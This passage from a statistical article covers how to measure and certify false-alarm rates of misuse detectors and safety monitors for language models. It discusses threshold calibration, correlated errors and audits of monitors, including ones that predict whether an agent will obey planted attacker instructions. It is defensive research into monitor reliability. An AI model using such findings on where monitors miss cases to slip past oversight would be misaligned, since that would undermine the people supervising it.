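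| Who is involved in the 50 false matches | Standard error, relative to the rate | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, once each | about 14% | about 499,500 |
| Five people, each with ten others | 44% | 51,000 |
| One person, with 50 others | 100% | 10,000 |

When five people cause all the errors, the measured error rate is about as precise as if there had been only five independent errors, with a relative standard error of about 45% (1/√5). A tester should therefore count the people who cause errors as well as the errors themselves. ISO/IEC recommend a histogram of false match rates by person, which can reveal a few "golden faces" responsible for most of the false matches.

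To get a confidence interval, Fogliato and colleagues calculate the effective sample size as

n* = q̂(1 − q̂)/Var(q̂)

and use it in place of n in the Wilson interval. For the five people in the table, the 95% interval runs from 0.004% to 0.023%. If the tester treated the pairs as independent, it would run from 0.008% to 0.013%. The method never lets n* fall below half the number of people. This minimum matters when there are no false matches, because the estimated variance is then zero and the formula for n* is undefined. Without other evidence about the correlation, a clean test of 1,000 people is then safely worth only 500 pairs.

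### Resampling people instead of pairs

The bootstrap can also account for dependence, but only if it resamples people rather than pairs. If it draws pairs at random, nearly every new sample contains about the same number of a wolf's 999 pairs, so the samples vary too little and the interval is too narrow. If it draws people, all of a wolf's false matches are missing from some samples and appear two or three times in others. The samples then vary roughly as much as real tests on different groups of people would.

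Resampling people can still produce intervals that are too narrow. The *subsets bootstrap*, long used in face recognition, draws people at random and includes every comparison that involves each of them, even comparisons with people it hasn't drawn. This randomizes only one side of each pair. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the method underestimates the variance, and their formula implies that in a large test with correlated pairs, its estimate is only about a quarter of the true variance. The interval is then about half as wide as it should be, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 67% of the time.

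The *vertex bootstrap* instead includes a pair only if it draws both people. If it draws one person twice and the other three times, their pair counts six times. The *double-or-nothing bootstrap* randomly gives each person a weight of zero or two, and each pair's weight is the product of its two people's weights. Both methods estimate the variance correctly in large tests.

The example procedure in the ISO/IEC annex samples people, then samples a new set of comparison records for each person. This breaks up the dependence caused by lambs (people who are easy to impersonate). The procedure also closely resembles a two-level method that Fogliato and colleagues strongly advise against.

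Even the better bootstraps are unreliable when errors are rare. In simulations with 50 people and five images each, their intervals were too wide to be useful at a false match rate of 0.1%. On police photographs, again with 50 people at a time, they were too narrow at a rate of 0.01%. The Wilson interval with the effective sample size did better, though not perfectly, and the paper recommends it for low error rates. The remaining inaccuracy may be because photographs taken on the same day can share a camera and lighting, which correlates the results of pairs that have no person in common.

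### Prompts made from templates

A misuse detector scores one text at a time, so its test data usually form simple groups rather than overlapping pairs. Suppose a developer writes 200 templates, such as "How does [chemical] affect [organ]?", and fills each one in 50 ways to make 10,000 harmless prompts. If the detector wrongly flags one prompt, it is more likely to flag others from the same template.

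Let m be the number of prompts per template, v the variance of the result on a single prompt, and ρ the correlation between the results on two prompts from the same template. The number of false alarms from one template then has the variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the prompts were independent, it would be mv. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the *design effect*, and the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by it. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to 10,000/10.8, or about 930, independent ones.

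A correlation of 0.2 would arise, for example, if most templates never caused false alarms and a few rare bad ones caused them on a fifth of their prompts. A tester who sees no false alarms has then effectively checked 200 templates and found no bad ones. By the rule of 3, up to 1.5% of all templates could still be bad. Since a bad template triggers the detector on a fifth of its prompts, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%.

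More prompts from the same templates would hardly lower this bound, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. The next table shows the alternatives, all with ρ = 0.2.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 926 | 0.32% |
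| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 992 | 0.30% |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 1,724 | 0.17% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,556 | 0.054% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |

In the running example, a developer who ignored the templates would promise at most 3,000 false alarms a day, even though the data are consistent with as many as 32,000.

ρ is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the flags if the test produces no false alarms. The tester can lower the threshold until there are enough false alarms and estimate ρ there. In Fogliato and colleagues' simulations of faces, the correlation fell as errors became rarer, so an estimate from a lower threshold may be somewhat too high, which is safer than too low. The estimate could still be wrong for a particular detector. The cautious alternative is to count each template as one test.

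### The counterpart of the person in AI data

In live traffic, the counterpart of the person is usually the user. A toxicologist or a professional network security tester may trigger false alarms every week, while most users never trigger one. In a collection written by a language model, the counterpart is the template or original question that the model varied. In long chats, it is the conversation, because a detector that reads the whole history rescores much of the same text at every turn.

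The source dataset can also be the unit that counts as one test. Lee and colleagues drew their 1,500 harmless prompts from three public collections. If the false-positive rate varies a lot between collections, the relevant sample size for predicting the rate on a new kind of text is three.

These groups are often nested, with several exchanges in each conversation and several conversations from each user. The bootstrap should then resample whole users, with all their conversations, to preserve the dependence within each user. Sometimes the groups cross, as when many users copy the same prompt. The analysis then has to account for both the user and the prompt, much as it accounts for both people in a biometric comparison.

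Avoiding dependence is simpler than correcting for it. Mansfield and Wayman note that ten samples from each of 100 people don't give the same certainty as one sample from each of 1,000. ISO/IEC describe the ideal test as many people making one attempt each, but accept repeated attempts because recruiting new people is expensive. A company with a busy service has less need for this compromise, because it can draw one exchange from each of 6,000 users about as easily as 60 exchanges from each of 100.

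A sample with one exchange per user estimates the false-positive rate for an average user. Heavy users send more of the traffic and may have a different rate. To predict the total number of false alarms, the company must weight each sampled exchange by the number of exchanges that user sends. Mansfield and Wayman prefer to average over users, because an average over attempts mainly reflects heavy users. Both averages are useful, but they can differ widely, so a paper should state which one it reports.

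### How false alarms accumulate

A person who uses a service often gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each harmless exchange has a probability p of triggering a false flag. If the flags are independent, a user who sends n exchanges escapes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false flag is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 39% chance of at least one false flag. To reduce this chance to 1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.001% per exchange. Showing that a detector meets that rate takes at least 300,000 independent harmless examples.

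The formula fails if the flags are dependent, but some limits hold regardless. Gao states them as

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

A user's chance of at least one flag, R, is at least the chance on a single exchange, p, and at most the sum of the chances on all n exchanges, np. R equals p if the detector always flags either all of a user's exchanges or none, and np if it never flags the same user twice. For the user with 1,000 exchanges, the limits are 0.05% and 50%.

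False flags probably cluster on certain users, which puts the true figure below 39% but means the affected users receive more flags each. A thousand users receive 500 false flags on average, whether or not the flags are independent. If they are independent, about 393 users receive at least one. If instead 5% of users have a false-positive rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero, 50 users receive about ten flags each.

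Suppose the company suspends anyone with three flags. If false flags were independent, it would wrongly suspend about 14 of the 1,000 users, but with the clustered flags it would suspend nearly all of the 50. Clustering means that fewer people are falsely flagged but more are wrongly suspended. A company that bans repeat offenders therefore can't treat several flags on one account as independent evidence.

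### Face searches and repeated attempts

The same formula applies when a biometric system searches for one face among many. If each comparison has a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 16,000 photographs has a 1.6% chance of returning at least one photograph of the wrong person. For 691,282 photographs, the chance is 50%. ISO/IEC show results for a face recognition system on databases of these two sizes and three in between, and the results approximately match the formula.

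It doesn't work for every system. Some algorithms use a fast search that skips most comparisons, or adjust each score according to the other photographs in the database. With these algorithms, the share of searches that return a stranger may stay constant as the database grows, while the system misses more of the people it should find.

Repeated attempts at a biometric check raise the same issue. Mansfield and Wayman distinguish the false match rate, measured per comparison, from the false accept rate, measured per transaction, which may include several attempts. If a system allows three attempts and has a false match rate of 0.1%, an intruder would have about a 0.3% chance of getting in if the attempts were independent. But the intruder presents the same finger or face each time, so the attempts are correlated and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%. For this reason, ISO/IEC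 require testers to measure the false accept rate on complete transactions instead of calculating it from single comparisons.

### Ten years of mammograms

Breast screening provides the best evidence on how false alarms accumulate for individuals. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, studied nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. They counted a false positive when a woman was recalled for further examination but was not diagnosed with breast cancer within a year or before her next screening, whichever came first. The study compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. The last column of the table applies the independence formula to the study's rates per examination, for ten annual or five biennial screenings.

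| Screening | False positives per examination | Estimated chance of at least one in ten years | Chance under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, every year | 8.2% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Tomosynthesis, every year | 6.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Digital, every two years | 9.5% | 38.1% | 39.3% |
| Tomosynthesis, every two years | 8.5% | 35.7% | 35.9% |

About half of women screened every year for a decade can therefore expect at least one false positive, although the rate per examination is below 10%. Screening every two years reduces the risk considerably because it halves the number of examinations, even though each one is slightly more likely to produce a false positive.

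The independence formula comes within about a percentage point of each estimate, but this doesn't prove that a woman's results are independent. The women had only 3.3 examinations each on average, so the researchers estimated the ten-year risk with a statistical model that also allowed for ageing, deaths and cancer diagnoses. For a milder outcome, a recommendation to return for an early follow-up scan, the formula gives 14.0% for annual tomosynthesis and the study gives 16.6%. Positive correlation between a woman's results would make the formula's figure too high, but here it is too low, so something else must account for the gap.

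Individual risks also varied widely around an average of about 50%. Among women in their forties who had tomosynthesis every year, the ten-year risk of a false-positive recall was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense breasts.

European programmes report much lower figures. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, which uses data from Norway's national programme, gives a false-positive rate of 4.5% for a woman's first screening and 2.5% for later ones. It reports that women who started screening at 50 had an average of 0.147 false positives each between the ages of 50 and 69. So at most 14.7% of them had a false positive, and fewer if some had several.

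Another study of organized screening, *Breast cancer survivors' risk of interval cancers and false positive results*, found false-positive rates of 2.7% at the first screening and 1.6% at later ones among women who had never had breast cancer. When the rate varies between screenings, the formula multiplies the chances of avoiding a false positive at each one. If results were independent, the risk of at least one false positive in ten screenings would be 1 − 0.973 × 0.984⁹ = 16%. The American risk was more than twice as high after only five biennial screenings, mainly because the recall rate at each screening was much higher.

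### Choosing the unit of alarm

The *unit of alarm* is what a tester counts as one test for a false alarm, such as an exchange, a conversation or a user's activity over a month. Changing the unit can greatly change the reported rate, even if the detector stays the same. The table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, ten exchanges per conversation and 20 exchanges per user per day.

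| Unit of alarm | Harmless exchanges | Share of units with a false alarm, under independence | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| User, one day | 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| User, 30 days | 600 | 26% | 30% |
| User, one year | 7,300 | 97% | 100% |

The right unit depends on what the company does after a flag. If the detector blocks a single answer, the user loses one exchange, so the exchange is the natural unit. If a flag sends the whole conversation to a reviewer, several flags in that conversation lead to only one review, so the tester should count conversations. For suspensions and bans, the unit should be the user over a stated period, and only a wrongful suspension or ban should count as a false alarm. A system that takes all of these actions needs a separate false-positive rate for each.

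The test data must consist of the same units as the claim. To claim a false-positive rate of 0.05% per conversation, a company needs at least 6,000 harmless conversations. These must be complete, because separate exchanges don't show how flags cluster. Gao makes the same point about AI agents that attempt a task several times: adding more single attempts to the test can't correct a wrong choice of unit.

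Sensitivity has to use the same unit as the false-positive rate. An attacker who sends five harmful requests in a conversation gives the detector five chances, so sensitivity is usually higher per conversation than per exchange. If a paper counts detections by conversation but false alarms by exchange, the detector looks better than it is. The accumulation formula is especially unreliable for sensitivity, because an attacker who finds a wording that evades the detector will probably keep using it.

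### Detectors that score every token or step

Some detectors produce a new score for every token of an answer, every step of a model's reasoning or every turn of a conversation. A harmless answer of 1,000 tokens then gives the detector 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. These chances are not independent, because scores on neighbouring tokens are strongly related, especially if the detector uses a running average. If they were independent, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per token would stop 39% of such answers, and keeping the rate per answer at 0.05% would require a rate per token of about one in two million.

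*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting each whole sequence as one test. Its monitor raises an alarm at the first step where a safety score falls below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe sequences in which this happens at any step. Each sequence's result therefore depends only on its lowest score. In one experiment, Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, rescored conversations after each turn. A thousand safe conversations would count as a thousand tests in this design, however many turns they contained.

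Counting each answer as one test also gives the right sample size. A developer who checks a million harmless tokens from 1,000 answers has at most 1,000 tests. If none of the answers triggers an alarm, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 0.3% per answer.

The resulting rate applies only to sequences of similar length. Schirmer and colleagues use the same threshold at every step, so a longer conversation usually has more chances to cross it. They note that scores may also change systematically from early to late steps, and suggest setting a separate threshold for each step as future work. Kramár and colleagues found that length can matter a great deal with the running average. A developer should therefore report the false-positive rate separately for short and long sequences, with enough independent sequences of each kind to support both rates.

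## Setting the threshold and checking it on new data

The sample sizes given so far assume that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the harmless examples. In practice, developers choose thresholds by looking at scores. If they then test the detector on the same examples, it looks better than it is.

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 independent harmless examples and sets the threshold at the highest score. The detector flags only scores above the threshold, so its measured false-positive rate on these examples is zero, as it would be for any detector. A new harmless example is as likely as any of the original 1,000 to have the highest score of all 1,001, so the detector has a 1 in 1,001 chance of flagging it. The expected false-positive rate on new examples is therefore about 0.1%, or 10,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

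The actual false-positive rate depends on the sample. It exceeds α only if none of the 1,000 examples came from the highest-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic. The probability of this is (1 − α)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when α is 0.3%. The developer therefore has a 5% chance of getting more than 30,000 false alarms a day.

This is the same calculation as for the rule of 3, except that the number of false alarms is fixed at zero and the threshold varies, rather than the other way around. The upper bound of 3/n therefore still holds, although the measured rate of zero is misleading. The bound fails if the developer trained the detector on these examples or used them to pick the best of several detectors.

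Many developers lower the threshold until the detector flags the share of negatives they can tolerate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with 1,000 datasets of about 500 negatives each and a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which measures the rate on five parts of the data and averages the results, did no better. When there is no detector to train, the average over five equal parts is the same as the rate on the whole dataset.

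### A threshold from ranked scores

Neyman–Pearson classification minimizes a detector's miss rate while keeping its false-positive rate under a limit. Tong and colleagues' method works with any detector that produces a score, but it requires a calibration set of n independent negatives not used in training.

The developer ranks the calibration scores and sets the threshold so that k of them lie above it. Let t be the score that a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold lies below t, and then at most k calibration scores can lie above t. Each score lies above t with probability α, so the binomial distribution gives

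P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The developer picks the largest k for which this probability is at most δ, for example 5%. The strictest choice is k = 0, the top score. If even that fails, no threshold from this sample will do. The minimum sample therefore follows from (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

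At 95% confidence this gives 59 negatives for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. (Tong and colleagues' paper swaps two of its other examples. A 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 negatives, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45.)

For the running example's limit of 0.05%, the minimum is 5,990 negatives. A developer with only that many must use the top score as the threshold, so a single odd text determines it. The expected false-positive rate is then 0.017%, a third of the limit, and the threshold is stricter than it needs to be, which lowers sensitivity. With 58,200 negatives, 20 scores may lie above the threshold. The expected rate rises to 0.036%, closer to the limit, and the developer can be just as confident that the limit is met.

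Gao shows that the guarantee still holds when scores are tied if the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold, but it can fail if the detector also flags scores equal to the threshold. When a language model grades texts from 0 to 10, hundreds of negatives may share the top score. A detector that flags only scores above the threshold might then flag nothing.

### Limiting only the average

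Conformal risk control needs fewer examples but promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for false alarms, amounts to choosing the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where k is again the number of calibration negatives above the threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next example as if it were certain to be a false alarm. The proof uses the symmetry argument from the start of this section: a new example is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores.

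With k = 0, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so 999 negatives are enough for a limit of 0.1%, a third of what the high-probability rule needs. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the limit applies only to the average over both the calibration data and the new case. A company has only one calibration set, and if it sets the threshold with 999 negatives, its true false-positive rate has a 37% chance of being above 0.1%.

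The next table compares the rules for a limit of 0.1%. The third and fourth columns describe the conformal rule's risk, and the last two describe the high-probability rule at 95% confidence.

| Calibration negatives | Scores above threshold, conformal | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1% | Rate exceeded one time in 20 | Scores above threshold, high-probability | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
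| 999 | 0 | 37% | 0.30% | no valid threshold | – |
| 2,999 | 2 | 42% | 0.21% | 0 | 0.033% |
| 9,999 | 9 | 46% | 0.16% | 4 | 0.050% |
| 99,999 | 99 | 49% | 0.12% | 83 | 0.084% |

More data doesn't make the conformal rule less likely to exceed the limit, but it makes the excess smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues' own results have the same pattern. They set a 10% limit on the share of pixels that a program missed when outlining gut polyps, and used 1,000 images for calibration. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large minority of the splits probably exceeded 10%.

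Limiting the average false-positive rate can still be the right choice for a company that recalibrates every week with fresh data. Its rate will be above the target in some weeks and below it in others, but over a year the conformal rule keeps the total number of false alarms near the target. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year should use the high-probability rule.

Both rules are also harder to meet when a company wants a separate limit for each kind of request. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to the commands that AI agents send to other software, with a separate threshold for each kind of field. It limits missed attacks rather than false alarms, but the arithmetic is the same. Fields that name a target, such as a recipient or an account, appeared 145 to 531 times in the calibration sets, so their lowest possible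 limits were 0.2% to 0.7%. Fields with credentials appeared at most 22 times, and their lowest possible limit averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The method pools such rare fields with others.

Separate limits are useful because an overall limit can hide errors concentrated in one topic. If 1% of a company's harmless traffic concerns biology, an overall false-positive rate of 0.05% allows a rate as high as 5% on biology questions. Setting a separate limit of 0.1% for biology would take 999 harmless biology questions under the conformal rule and 2,995 under the other rule.

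### A comparison on language models

Schirmer and colleagues tested both approaches on the monitors described earlier, which rescore an answer or conversation at every step. In one experiment, they monitored two language models solving mathematics problems to detect wrong solutions. Mistral-7B solved 26% of the problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90%. A second experiment used conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, and a third used single exchanges labelled as harmful or harmless.

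Each approach kept false alarms within its guarantee in all the experiments. On the mathematics problems, the conformal rule detected more wrong solutions, as expected from its less cautious threshold, and detected them slightly earlier. Part of its advantage may arise because the researchers based the high-probability method on a general inequality (the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound) instead of the exact binomial calculation. For yes-or-no errors, the general inequality is somewhat looser and leads to a stricter threshold than necessary.

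A more complex method, which estimates at each step how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed solution, exceeded its guaranteed limit on Mistral's solutions when that limit was set at 5% and at 10%. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. A classifier trained for the task detected nearly all the harmful exchanges, while Llama Guard detected under 80% of the harmful conversations.

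The lowest false-alarm limit in these experiments was about 5%, where the two rules need only 19 and 59 negatives. The results therefore show that both rules work when calibration data are plentiful relative to the limit. We can infer little from them about how much sensitivity each rule would lose at 0.05%, where the minimums are 1,999 and 5,990 negatives.

### Choosing among several detectors

The rules so far cover one detector. A developer who calibrates 20 detectors and keeps the one with the best result is more likely to end up with one that passed by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and an overall δ of 5%, each must pass with a δ of 0.25%. This doubles the minimum sample for a false-positive limit of 0.05% to about 12,000.

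*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to detectors that have no threshold to adjust. Many commercial language models return a verdict such as "block" or "allow" but no probability, so the developer can change the detector's strictness only by rewriting its instructions. The simpler of the paper's two methods generates a fixed pool of instructions using training data, calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each on separate certification data, and keeps those whose corrected bound is under the limit. It then selects the one that lets through the most harmless requests, or returns nothing if none qualifies.

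They limit missed attacks and then minimize false alarms. The problem here is to limit false alarms and then minimize missed attacks, so a developer could use the same method with the roles of the harmful and harmless examples swapped.

The second method repeatedly revises the instructions using earlier certification results. This would normally make the certification data unreliable for certification, because each revision could fit chance patterns in them. The method therefore limits how much information from those data reaches the search. It first calculates a bound on the training data and checks the certification data only if that bound is under the limit. If the certification data support the training bound, the search receives only that bound. Otherwise, it receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search must stop when the budget runs out.

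### Gao's audit

Gao applied the high-probability rule to monitors in four settings, with limits of 5% and 10%. The first monitor recognizes high-stakes requests (the Models Under Pressure benchmark), and the second predicts whether a small language model will refuse a request (LASR). The third predicts whether an AI agent will obey instructions an attacker planted in its data (AgentDojo), and the fourth predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench). None detects misuse by users, but the statistical problem is the same.

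Each setting has a text-based monitor, a probe, and a joint monitor that combines them. The table gives the joint monitor's results, first for the 5% limit and then for the 10% limit.

| Benchmark | Calibration negatives | Scores above the threshold | False-positive rate on test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0 / 2 | 0.7% / 2.3% | 64% / 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 11 / 27 | 2.4% / 9.1% | 72% / 78% |
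| AgentDojo | 100 | 1 / 4 | 0% / 20.0% | 3% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | – | – |

On the first two benchmarks, the joint monitor kept false alarms under the limits but fell short of the 80% sensitivity that Gao had required in advance. In the LASR test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, including 52 in the part used to set the thresholds. When Gao dropped these 207, the rates hardly changed.

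The result mentioned at the start came from AgentDojo, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positives at the 5% threshold. That probe averages activations over the whole request, and Gao had designated it as secondary. The three main monitors had AUROCs of about 0.8 and each caught one or two of the 38. Even with so few positives, the secondary probe's sensitivity at this threshold is clearly low, since the upper end of its exact 95% confidence interval is 9.3%.

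The 10% thresholds failed in the other direction, producing too many false alarms. The probe flagged 14 of 75 negatives (18.7%), and the other two main monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a threshold with four of 100 calibration scores above it would have produced about 3.7 false alarms on average. The probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%, even allowing for chance variation in the calibration sample. The test cases, which used different tasks, therefore probably differed from the calibration cases in a way that raised the scores. Nobody could have detected this difference from the calibration data alone.

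On ST-WebAgentBench, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but the 23 calibration negatives were too few to keep the false-positive rate below even 10% with 95% confidence, which requires 29. The lowest limit that 23 can support is 12.2%. In this case, Gao's procedure sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

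More calibration data would have solved only this last problem. In a follow-up experiment on LASR, Gao retrained the monitor specifically for false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but sensitivity at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. The gain may not be reliable, because a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original and Gao had already seen the test results.

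In one example from the audit, the text-based monitor on AgentDojo raised two false alarms at the 5% limit, both on tasks that used the messaging program Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. With only two false alarms, this concentration could be due to chance, but a limit on the overall rate would not have prevented it.

### Locking the threshold

Developers of cancer tests guard against these problems by locking the whole test, including its threshold, before they look at the validation participants' results. *Detecting Cancer Signal Across Multiple Cancers With One Blood Draw* (Klein, Richards and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked for Galleri, a blood test for more than 50 kinds of cancer. The study enrolled 15,254 people with and without cancer and had three parts: discovery, development and a final validation on an independent group.

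The developers trained the classifier to target a specificity of 99.4%, or a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and locked it before the final analysis. Among 1,254 people whom doctors confirmed to be free of cancer a year later, the false-positive rate was 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.0%. That is about six false positives, compared with seven or eight at the target rate. The result is consistent with the target, but the sample was too small to distinguish the target rate from 0.3% or 0.9%.

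Galleri's maker had also restricted access to the data during development. According to GRAIL (2019), the analysis followed a plan written in advance, and the company locked the clinical records and laboratory results and kept people working with one from seeing the other. People who process blood samples without knowing the diagnoses can't adjust the results to fit them, even unintentionally.

A threshold set on one dataset can give a much higher false-positive rate on another. *Evaluating Stacked Methylation Markers for Blood-Based Multicancer Detection* describes a test based on chemical marks on DNA at three places in the genome. Its thresholds were set on a large public collection of tumour samples, where the false-positive rate was 0% for colon cancer and 4% for breast cancer. On independent samples, the rates were 17% and 6%. The 17% is three of 18 normal samples, with an exact confidence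 interval of 4% to 41%. The first rates were also measured on the data used to set the thresholds, which tends to make them too low, and the comparison can't separate this effect from a real difference between the collections.

NIST's face recognition tests use fixed thresholds to make such differences visible. The testers find the threshold at which an algorithm reaches a chosen false match rate on one set of photographs, then apply the same threshold to other groups of people. Suppose a threshold gives one false match in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another. If the testers had reset the threshold for each group, both would have shown one in a million, and the difference would have appeared only as more misses in the second group. An airport gate uses the same threshold for everyone, so travellers experience the fixed-threshold result.

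For a misuse detector, the equivalent is to set the threshold on a calibration set, lock it, and test it on examples from a later date or another source. This tests the assumptions behind the calibration bound, such as that the examples are independent and that the traffic hasn't changed.

To be likely to see no false alarms on the second set, a developer needs a stricter threshold than the calibration rule requires. Suppose the threshold is the top score of 6,000 calibration negatives, which supports a limit of 0.05%. A detector passes a zero-error test on 6,000 new negatives only if the highest of all 12,000 scores falls in the first set, so a sound detector would fail half the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the threshold must be the top score of 54,000 calibration negatives. Alternatively, the developer can use a larger test that allows some errors.

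If a developer changes the threshold after a failed test, the test set becomes a second calibration set, and they need new examples for the next test.

### From WildChat to production traffic

Anthropic's classifiers are the best public example of misuse detectors with thresholds set on one dataset and flag rates measured on another. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot, aiming for a flag rate of 0.1%. They also report the share of Anthropic's production traffic that each system refused. The last column applies the production rates to the running example.

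| System | Flag rate on WildChat | Refusal rate on production traffic | Refusals per 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 0.1% | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 0.1% | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage system | 0.1% (second stage alone) | 0.036% | 3,600 |

All three systems flagged a smaller share of production traffic than of WildChat, by factors of 1.4 to 2.8. In the two-stage system, part of the difference must come from the first stage, which passes on only about a tenth of the traffic. The change was in the company's favour, but a company whose customers were mostly biologists might have seen a higher flag rate in production.

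The first two systems had the same flag rate on WildChat, yet one refused nearly twice as much production traffic as the other. Matching flag rates on a public dataset therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison of sensitivity, because the detectors may still flag real users' traffic at different rates. Sampling error may account for some of the gap. The paper doesn't give the size of the calibration sample, but if it was 10,000 exchanges, only ten would have scored above each threshold.

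In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original system in 2025. But their own version of the older design, with its threshold set on WildChat, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement from 0.38% therefore seems to come from retraining and a different threshold, not from the new design. The new design's clearer advantages are that it needs less computation and that fewer attacks succeeded against it.

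### Uncertainty in sensitivity

An error in the threshold also changes how much misuse the detector catches. Suppose the scores of negatives and positives follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that sensitivity is 80% at a false-positive rate of exactly 0.05%. The table gives the range in which the true rates fall nine times in ten when the developer sets the threshold by rank.

| Calibration negatives | Scores above the threshold | True false-positive rate | True sensitivity |
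|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.005% to 0.30% | 60% to 92% |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0.001% to 0.05% | 43% to 80% |
| 58,200 | 20 | 0.024% to 0.05% | 74% to 80% |

With 6,000 negatives, the false-positive rate stays under 0.05% as expected, but an unusually high top score among them could nearly halve sensitivity. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real scores may not follow normal distributions, especially at the extremes.

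Having few positives adds a separate error to the estimated detection rate. If a detector catches 30 of 38 positives, the estimate is 79%, with an exact 95% interval from about 63% to 90%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. A margin of plus or minus five percentage points takes about 250 independent positives, however many negatives there are. Collecting that many is hard when real misuse is rare, so developers often use attacks they have commissioned or generated.

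Which of the two errors the interval should include depends on the claim. If a company reports the sensitivity of the detector it runs, with the threshold locked, the interval only needs to include sampling error from the positives. If a paper reports sensitivity "at a false-positive rate of 0.05%", the interval must also include uncertainty about which threshold gives that rate. Papers often omit this uncertainty by reading the threshold off the test negatives and treating it as exact.

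Tong and colleagues include both errors in a variant of the ROC curve. For each threshold, the curve plots an upper bound on the false-positive rate against a range for sensitivity. The bound comes from the calibration negatives, and the range comes from positives that the developer kept out of training. If the bound and the range each have a 5% chance of being wrong, both are right with at least 90% probability. Allowing each a 2.5% chance raises this to at least 95%.

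A bootstrap can also combine the errors if it resamples both negatives and positives and recalculates the threshold each time. But this requires a fair number of negatives above the threshold. If the threshold is the highest negative score, about 63% of the resamples include that example and give the same threshold, and none can give a higher one. The interval would therefore understate the risk that the threshold is too low and the false-positive rate too high.

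## Estimating rates too small to observe

A threshold set by rank needs about 300,000 harmless examples to support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 0.001%, or 100 false alarms a day in the running example. With 10,000 examples, even a threshold at the highest score only supports a claim that the rate is below 0.03%.

But a ranking ignores the distances between scores. If the harmless scores thin out quickly and the highest is far below the threshold, the true rate is probably much lower than 0.03%. Extreme value theory uses this information to estimate the rate. Engineers and meteorologists use the same theory to estimate the chance of a stronger wind or a larger tsunami than any on record.

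### Fitting the tail

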